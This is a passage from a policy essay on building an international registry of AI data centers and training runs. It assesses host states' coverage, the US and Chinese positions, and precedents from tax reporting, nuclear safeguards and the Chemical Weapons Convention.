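Operators often divide a site among many jobs and customers. The power capacities are also estimates, and Epoch AI says in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that about 80 percent of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. According to Epoch AI, the database covers roughly 46 percent of the world's AI computing power. Most of its sites are American, so it could be missing a large site elsewhere.

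### What the host states' records would contain

If every country except the United States and China joined a registry, it would cover about 18 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's estimate. Adding China would raise this to 28 percent, and adding the United States instead would raise it to 90 percent. China's absence matters a great deal for a treaty between rivals, but the registry would miss far more computing power without the United States.

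Eighteen percent is still enough for some very large training runs. The Nusajaya site in Johor could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in Biden's revoked order, in about five days. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates the site's capacity from satellite and drone images and company statements, and assumes that the operator finished the newest buildings on schedule. It lists the chips' owner as unknown and names no user. Malaysian officials could require the operator to identify both.

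Host states could also record the foreign computing power that Chinese developers rent, which is missing from the Chinese totals in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, according to a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). At 16-bit precision, those chips have the computing power of about 82,000 H100s, roughly what Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates for Huawei's entire data center in Inner Mongolia.

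American officials should learn of some of these arrangements through license applications under the US remote-access rule. A Malaysian record would give Malaysia its own copy of this information and would also cover American and European customers.

The registry would have no operator reports from Tennessee, Texas or Inner Mongolia. The EU could fill part of this gap, because its notification rule applies wherever the chips are. If the Commission shared developers' notices, the registry could include many of the largest American runs without the US government's help. It would still lack the locations of those runs, and would miss any model that a company kept for its own use or sold only outside Europe.

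### The American position

The US government has repeatedly rejected international AI governance. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). In a statement to the UN that year, the US government called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive." Kratsios repeated the point in February 2026 and said that AI governance "must be local" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*).

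These statements are directed at international bodies with power over AI. They leave room for national reporting laws, and the statement to the UN says that AI governance must respect national sovereignty. Norway could fairly describe a law about data centers in Norway as local. An exchange of records between Norway and Malaysia would be harder to present that way, but it wouldn't give anyone central control. A consortium like the one Behrens and colleagues propose would be much more likely to provoke the US government.

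The United States does want other countries to follow some common rules. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes an executive order on AI exports that aims for the whole world to adopt American technology, standards and governance models. The reports that BIS collects from data centers abroad similarly suggest that, in practice, the United States accepts international reporting when it receives the reports, although no official statement says so.

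A host country that needs American chips may hesitate to demand information from American developers if US officials object. It would have a stronger case if it asked only for figures that its data centers already give to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

### China's position and the talks so far

China has been much friendlier to international institutions than the United States. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, China's ambassador spoke about closing the gap between countries with and without AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026)). In Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews'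 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

China also has more practice with registration than the United States. It already requires companies to register and test AI models, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that its rules, the most detailed in the world, haven't dramatically slowed innovation. But these records cover models. China would find a full chip inventory far more awkward to share, because it would include the chips smuggled in despite American export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate puts these in the hundreds of thousands.

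The two governments are at least talking. Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced new channels for consultation, though specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called their promise uncertain. During Xi's return visit in September, the two sides set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text still uses "AI," as shown in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both versions.

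Neither text's description of the dialogue mentions data centers or training runs. After the November meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That agreement is also very different from an exchange of records. The incident channel is closer to one, since an official who received a warning about a model would probably want to know where it was running and who controlled the chips.

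Other governments have discussed access to computing power more than reporting on it. The Geneva meeting drew delegations from 163 countries, and its recurring themes included infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children and unequal access to AI, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). A registry might win wider support at the UN if its supporters presented it partly as a way to measure that unequal access, because governments can't easily share out computing power without knowing where it is.

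### The case for starting anyway

A partial registry has some immediate uses that don't require American or Chinese permission. Malaysia could learn who uses the chips at Nusajaya, and several host states together could find a developer that had split a training run across their countries.

Ordinary records from countries outside the registry can also help. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap alone doesn't prove smuggling, because trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. But with a Malaysian chip inventory, officials could check which chips had left, using trade figures that China had published for other purposes.

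There is less reason to hope that host states could set the format for everyone. The United States and China have little reason to adopt a Norwegian form if they negotiate their own. In the scenario Scher and colleagues describe, other countries join using the two powers' formats. Host states can improve their chances by recording chip types and quantities, which anyone can later convert into another unit.

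A better argument is that the registry would prepare countries for later limits on training. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, from AI Frontiers, describes inspectors who would work inside data centers, examine the equipment and question the staff. Officials who had already done this in Johor or Norway could train others. Their records would also become much more important if the United States and China ever limited training at home, because a developer that wanted to evade the limits would look for chips in other countries. Records of a site like Nusajaya would then be especially important, and more useful if they already went back several years.

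### The runs it would miss

Critics can reply that such an agreement may never come, and that until it does, the registry would leave out the training that matters most. mtslive argues in the newsletter post *America First* that only the United States can produce a frontier model. If so, host states would have operator records of frontier training only when American developers trained models abroad.

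They may do so more often. OpenAI is the intended user of a very large data center in Abu Dhabi, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that it will have more computing power in early 2028 than any single site has today. But American sites are growing too. The computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, the largest site would have about 5.3 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and the Abu Dhabi site would have well under half as many.

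Reporting rules could also push training back to the United States, and a registry would then lose the runs it was meant to record. But a reporting form alone is unlikely to have this effect, because delays are expensive. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. At that rate, a week's delay would cost about $10 million. A developer with chips available in Norway would therefore lose more by waiting for new ones in Texas than it would save by avoiding a few hundred hours of paperwork.

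A rule that made developers wait for approval would give them good reason to avoid the country, since leaving 100 megawatts of chips idle for two weeks would cost around $19 million. Host states that want to keep training runs in their records should therefore accept notices without requiring approval, at least at first.

Secrecy is probably a stronger reason to train at home than avoiding paperwork. A developer might keep its most valuable model in the United States whatever Norway required, and use foreign data centers to serve customers or train lesser models. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers. Much of what host states recorded would then be ordinary commercial work. Those records would help with planning electricity and supply but would contain little information about the most dangerous models.

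### Evidence that could settle the question

The registry's first year would be a good test of its coverage. Suppose developers notified the European Commission of ten new training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. If operators in the host states had reported work on only one of them, the critics would be largely right. If operators had reported work on four or five, the registry would be recording a substantial part of frontier training even without the United States and China.

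It would be harder to find out whether the rules had driven training away. Officials would need to compare the hours that chips spent on training before and after a rule took effect, and make the same comparison in a similar country without the rule. Electricity use wouldn't be enough, because an operator that lost a training customer could fill the building with other work. No host government has the earlier figures. Norway could get them by asking operators to include the previous year in their first report, which would cover a period before developers had a chance to react.

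Officials should also track how often they learned something from a record that they couldn't have learned from satellite images or company announcements, and whether they acted on it. Identifying the owner of the chips at Nusajaya would count. A request from the US or Chinese government for a host state's file after an AI incident would also count, and it would be the first sign that either government found the records useful.

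## Whether national reporting has grown into international regimes before

Host states can't run such a test until they have a registry, but they can look at how governments built international reporting systems for bank accounts, nuclear material and chemicals. Tax reporting on bank accounts is the best precedent for the national-first path. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed the treaty-first path, and the nuclear regime includes examples of both.

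### How an American tax law became a common standard

In 2010 the US Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) to find Americans who were hiding money abroad. The law requires foreign banks and other financial institutions to report their American customers' accounts to the IRS, the US tax authority. Without a penalty, a foreign bank might have ignored this demand. *Foreign Asset Reporting* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that payers must withhold 30 percent of certain payments to institutions that don't participate. A bank that refused to report would lose $3 million of a $10 million interest payment covered by the rule.

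At first, banks were supposed to report directly to the IRS, but some countries' laws didn't allow this. The United States then worked with France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain on an arrangement in which banks report to their own government, which passes the information to the IRS. The US Treasury's *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act* page now lists 113 jurisdictions with FATCA agreements, a few of which are still unsigned. Norway's agreement took effect in January 2014.

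Banks soon worried that other countries would copy the Americans, each in its own way. In *How tax transparency went global*, Pross recalls that the banks approached his employer, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that develops tax standards. They were willing to help with a global reporting system if there was only one. Belfield expects AI companies to push for common rules for the same reason, and the banks are a good precedent.

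The five European governments then agreed to exchange with one another the kind of information they would be sending to the United States. The OECD developed this into the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which it approved in 2014. Under the CRS, a Norwegian bank reports a British resident's balance, interest, dividends and sales of investments to the Norwegian tax authority. Norway sends the information to Britain every year without a request. Before the CRS, a tax authority usually had to ask for information and explain why it suspected someone.

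In October 2014, 51 jurisdictions signed the exchange agreement in Berlin. Pross says the signing took five minutes and replaced 1,275 separate negotiations, one for each pair of signatories. The first exchanges took place in 2017, seven years after Congress passed FATCA. According to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025), 127 jurisdictions have started exchanging data or promised to.

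This is strong evidence that one country's reporting law can grow into an international system, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. The United States could threaten banks almost everywhere. Governments also had an older convention on mutual assistance in tax matters, which already allowed automatic exchange. Pross says there wasn't time to negotiate a full new treaty. Norway and Malaysia have no similar convention for exchanging records of training runs. They would also gain less from an exchange than tax authorities do, because tax authorities can use foreign bank records to collect money from their own residents.

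The reporting conditions that BIS attaches to American chips are the nearest equivalent to FATCA in computing. Host governments could do what the five European countries did and exchange with each other the figures that their data centers already send to Washington. They would start with far fewer reports than FATCA produced, because FATCA reached banks in most of the world, while only data centers that apply for BIS approval send it the fullest reports.

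### The United States stayed out

The United States never joined the CRS, even though it promised in many of its FATCA agreements to work toward equal exchange. GAO found that Congress would first have to change several laws, for example to make American financial institutions report the account balances of foreign residents. In return, the IRS would learn nothing more about Americans' foreign accounts, because FATCA already supplied that information. BIS has a similar reason to stay out of a registry, since some foreign data centers already report to it directly.

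Some money moved to the United States, which had not joined the Common Reporting Standard. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, found that foreigners' deposits in tax havens fell by about $45 billion in the short term, while their deposits in the United States rose by about $55 billion. This supports the worry that a registry could push some training runs to the United States, although money is much easier to move than a two-month training run that needs 20,000 chips.

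The CRS still achieved a lot without the United States. According to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, Parrinello's 2026 review for the EU Tax Observatory, institutions had reported about €12.6 trillion of wealth to foreign tax authorities by 2022. In Denmark, the exchanges may have closed up to 70 percent of the offshore tax gap, the tax lost to wealth hidden abroad. Parrinello warns that other countries may not do as well, partly because some tax authorities are less able to use the data.

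China did join, and sent records to 81 partners in 2025. It agreed with the United States on the substance of a bilateral FATCA agreement in 2014, but the two countries still haven't signed it, so China may be more willing to exchange records through a multilateral system than directly with the United States. Members can also drop out. Russia sent records to 69 partners in 2021, but the OECD has had no data on its exchanges since then.

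The United States might be more flexible when it would receive new information. The OECD has since designed a similar system for cryptocurrency accounts. In July 2025, a White House working group recommended that officials consider adopting it, which would give the IRS data on Americans' crypto accounts abroad. The American rules were still pending in April 2026, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026).

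### What the tax reports missed

Each government supervises its own banks under the CRS. An international body, the Global Forum, reviews the participating countries' laws and how well they work in practice. It also checks whether a country can keep the data confidential before other countries send it any. The OECD reported in 2025 that 114 of the 118 jurisdictions it had assessed had the necessary laws, although some of those laws needed improvement.

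Enforcement has been much less consistent. Parrinello cites research finding that people repatriated up to 73 percent more money from tax havens that enforced the standard strongly. The research found no response where enforcement was weak. A reporting law could likewise have little effect if the host state never checked the reports.

Shell companies made it harder to identify who owned the wealth. Tax authorities could match between 82 and 96 percent of the accounts that individuals held directly. In Denmark and Great Britain, they could find the true owners of only 60 percent of the "passive" entities, which mainly hold investments. In data from 16 countries, companies and other legal entities held only 3 percent of the reported accounts but 48 percent of the wealth.

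This is a bad sign for a registry of training runs, because nearly every customer that rents thousands of chips is a company. But officials would have far fewer customers to investigate, so they could read each large contract and ask who was paying, which no tax authority could do for millions of bank accounts.

The rules also let some banks pass their reporting duty to others. Leaked records showed that a bank in the Isle of Man did not itself report 81 percent of the wealth of its customers from participating countries. Funds, trust companies and wealth managers had to report it instead, and customers controlled some of these firms. Parrinello recommends that banks report every account they maintain. For the same reason, a host state should get its figures from the data center's operator, even when a developer or leasing company offers to file them. This won't help much when the developer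 owns the data center.

The US government had trouble using the data it collected. GAO found that the IRS struggled to match banks' reports with tax returns because many taxpayer numbers were missing or wrong. The IRS had also given up on a comprehensive plan for using the information. Some foreign banks closed Americans' accounts or refused to open new ones because of the cost and risk of reporting. A small cloud company might likewise drop or refuse foreign customers if checking who owns them is expensive.

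### Nuclear accounting in Europe and South America

Nuclear safeguards are the records and inspections that governments use to show that nuclear material stays in permitted uses. Euratom, the European atomic energy community, began work in 1958, ten years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. According to EU Monitor, Euratom's treaty requires the European Commission to make operators keep records of ores and nuclear materials so that the Commission can account for them. Euratom also has its own inspectors.

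These regional records later became part of the global system. On April 5, 1973, Euratom and seven of its member states signed an agreement with the IAEA that covered all nuclear material in the seven countries' peaceful activities (Fischer, in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*). The IAEA now inspects in close cooperation with Euratom's teams, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

Euratom shows that a regional system can come first and still fit into a global one. It is weaker evidence for starting with separate national laws, because the member states created Euratom by treaty and gave the Commission authority over their operators. The IAEA notes that Euratom's charter, unlike those of the other regional systems, doesn't prohibit the use of nuclear material in weapons. The seven countries had to accept that limit separately, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Host states could likewise reuse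 their accounting in a later agreement on AI training, but they would have to negotiate any limits on training separately.

Argentina and Brazil provide a faster example. Both had nuclear programs, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 1990, their presidents announced a common system of accounting for nuclear material. The two countries began inspecting each other's facilities and opened talks with the IAEA, according to Nuclear Engineering International's timeline.

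In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil signed a treaty that banned nuclear explosives and created a joint agency, ABACC, to run their common system of accounting for nuclear material. In December the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement to place all nuclear material in both countries under IAEA safeguards. According to Marzo, Lee Gonzales and colleagues, the agreement took effect in March 1994, three years and four months after the first announcement. ABACC and the IAEA cooperate, but each can verify the records independently.

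The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has called ABACC "a technical solution to a political challenge" (IAEA). The political conditions were essential. Argentina and Brazil had already decided to end their nuclear rivalry, and each had a reason to open its facilities because it wanted to know what the other was doing.

This is encouraging for countries that don't want to wait for the great powers. But Norway and Malaysia aren't rivals as Argentina and Brazil were, and neither fears the other's AI models. The United States and China are a closer match. In the hypothetical scenario in MIRI's draft treaty, they exchange records before negotiating limits, which resembles what Argentina and Brazil did.

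Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the international commitment usually came before the national reporting. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA safeguards, which require a national accounting system. According to NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, this system measures how much nuclear material the country has received, produced, shipped or lost, and the government reports the results to the IAEA, which sends inspectors to check them.

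### What Iraq left out

Iraq had accepted these safeguards too. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 put the IAEA in charge of verifying the end of Iraq's nuclear weapons program. Mayhew (2023) writes that the inspections revealed significant nuclear activities that Iraq had failed to declare. Iraq had built some of the undeclared installations at Tuwaitha, a research center where the IAEA was already inspecting declared material.

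The earlier inspections had mainly checked whether Iraq still had the material it had declared, so inspectors could verify every declared item and still miss a weapons program nearby. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* concludes that the IAEA needed to detect undeclared materials and activities as well as the diversion of declared material. The discovery of Iraq's program depended on unusual powers that the Security Council gave inspectors after Iraq had lost a war, and a registry can't count on having such powers.

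The IAEA and its member states spent about five years reviewing the system. In May 1997 they agreed on the Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its existing safeguards agreement. It requires the country to report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make parts for enrichment, even if those factories hold no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only 24 hours' notice, and collect samples that may contain traces of undeclared work.

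With this information, the IAEA can look for contradictions. If a country makes centrifuge parts but declares no enrichment plant, inspectors can ask where the parts went. Officials running a compute registry could do the same if they compared purchases of large transformers, cooling systems and networking equipment as well as the sales and electricity records.

Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* notes that the IAEA's Additional Protocol is still voluntary. An Australian government paper, DFAT's *IAEA safeguards additional protocol*, argues that suppliers should refuse to sell nuclear goods to countries that haven't accepted it. Governments would find it much easier to include broad reporting and inspection rights in the first version of a registry than to persuade every member to add them later.

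### Chemicals and the treaty-first path

Negotiators in Geneva worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before countries signed it in 1993. It took effect on April 29, 1997. Members give up chemical weapons and send declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. New members have 30 days to declare any weapons, the plants that made them and relevant civilian industry, according to *Declarations* by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

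The common form for industry is based on three lists, or schedules, of chemicals. The first contains chemicals with very few peaceful uses, and the third includes some that companies make in large quantities for ordinary products. A fourth category covers many other chemical plants. Factory managers in India and Britain can therefore use the same lists to work out what to report.

Every member must also designate a national authority. Britain's is in the energy department, DESNZ, whose powers come from a 1996 law. Each year it sends the OPCW detailed declarations about British plants. Australia's law, passed in February 1994 (Australian Government (1994)), created an office to run the system and introduced permits, national inspectors and penalties for false statements.

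Britain and Australia passed these laws after countries had agreed on the Convention's text but before it took effect. This timing suggests a compromise for AI, in which governments could agree on a reporting form early and build national systems around it while they kept negotiating over limits, inspections and penalties.

The OPCW reviews the declarations and regularly inspects declared sites (WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025)). A member can also request a short-notice challenge inspection of another member. Diplomat Magazine (2015) reports that the OPCW had completed 3,000 inspections of civilian industry by August 2015, which works out to roughly 160 a year. Chemical companies also have trade secrets, so this record weakens the argument that AI companies could never accept foreign inspectors.

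Chemical companies also had a commercial reason to want their countries to join. The Convention restricts trade with non-members in chemicals on the first two schedules, so manufacturers in a country that stayed out would lose customers. Belfield's proposed chip agreement would apply far stronger pressure of the same kind.

Even so, routine inspections couldn't stop a government from leaving things out of its declarations. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and the OPCW repeatedly found gaps in what it declared. International investigators later held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack in April 2017. The treaty gave inspectors a legal basis for questioning Syria, but they still had to find what it had hidden.

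### How the cases compare

| Case | Source of leverage | Common form | Who checks | How long it took | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATCA and the CRS | 30 percent withholding by the US; later, tax data from other countries | Account holder, balance and income | National authorities, with international reviews | 7 years from the US law to the first CRS exchanges | Shell companies, uneven enforcement and US absence |
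| Euratom | Treaty powers over operators | Records of ores and nuclear materials | Euratom, later with the IAEA | 15 years from its start to the signed IAEA agreement | Its own charter allowed military use |
| Argentina and Brazil | Each wanted assurance about the other | Shared accounting system | ABACC and the IAEA | 3 years and 4 months from the announcement to IAEA safeguards | Depended on a political settlement |
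| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Treaty duties and access to nuclear supplies | National reports on materials and facilities | IAEA | 6 years from the discoveries in Iraq to the Additional Protocol | Missed Iraq's undeclared program |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Treaty duties and limits on trade with non-members | Declarations based on lists of chemicals | OPCW | Over 10 years to negotiate, then 4 to take effect | Incomplete declarations by Syria |

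None of these cases involved several countries passing separate reporting laws and then simply merging the results. The CRS comes closest, but it grew out of a law that one powerful country imposed on foreign banks. Argentina and Brazil agreed on common accounts at the start. The cases are therefore better evidence for an agreement among a few host states than for waiting for their separate laws to converge.

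Leverage also mattered more than the quality of the reporting form. Host states have nothing like the 30 percent withholding to make other countries join. Unless chip exporters help, host states will have to attract members by offering useful information.

### Where computing differs

Nuclear material stays dangerous for a very long time. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so the IAEA can keep using 8 kilograms of plutonium as its measure of a "significant quantity," roughly what a country might need for a first bomb. Chips lose their value much faster. At 16-bit precision, 5,000 of Nvidia's older A100s have about as much computing power as 690 B200s. A country that joined a compute registry late could therefore concentrate on recent chips, and a few thousand old ones missing from its records would matter less each year.

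Compute reporting rules would also become outdated faster than the CRS. The OECD finished an update to the CRS in 2023, but countries aren't due to start exchanging data under it until 2027, and some can take up to three years longer. If a compute registry took seven years to change its threshold, and the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of three each year, training a model that initially needed 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP by the time the threshold changed.

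The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better procedure, which lets members update its lists of chemicals without renegotiating the treaty. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, members agreed in 2019 to add the Novichok group, and the change took effect in June 2020. Two years is still slow for AI, so a registry should let a technical committee adjust reporting thresholds every year. Governments are more likely to accept this if the committee can't also change the limits on training.

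Computing also leaves much less physical evidence than separating plutonium does. In 1992, IAEA samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, though the work was already over. An inspector who visited the Norwegian data center a year after the sixty-day run would find the same chips whether they had trained one model or two. A finished model is some evidence of training, but a developer can copy it to another country and delete the original.

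Until chips can supply a reliable record of a training run, operators would have to save evidence during the run and keep it for several years. A registry started only after an accident would have little chance of reconstructing earlier runs that nobody had documented.

Finally, a few companies control most of the computing power, while the CRS depends on reports from huge numbers of banks, funds and trust companies. Officials could meet every large data-center operator in their country and inspect its sites regularly. But if one of those operators refused to report, the registry might miss half of the country's chips. A small country might also be reluctant to fine a company whose next data center it hoped to attract, unless its neighbors had adopted the same penalties.
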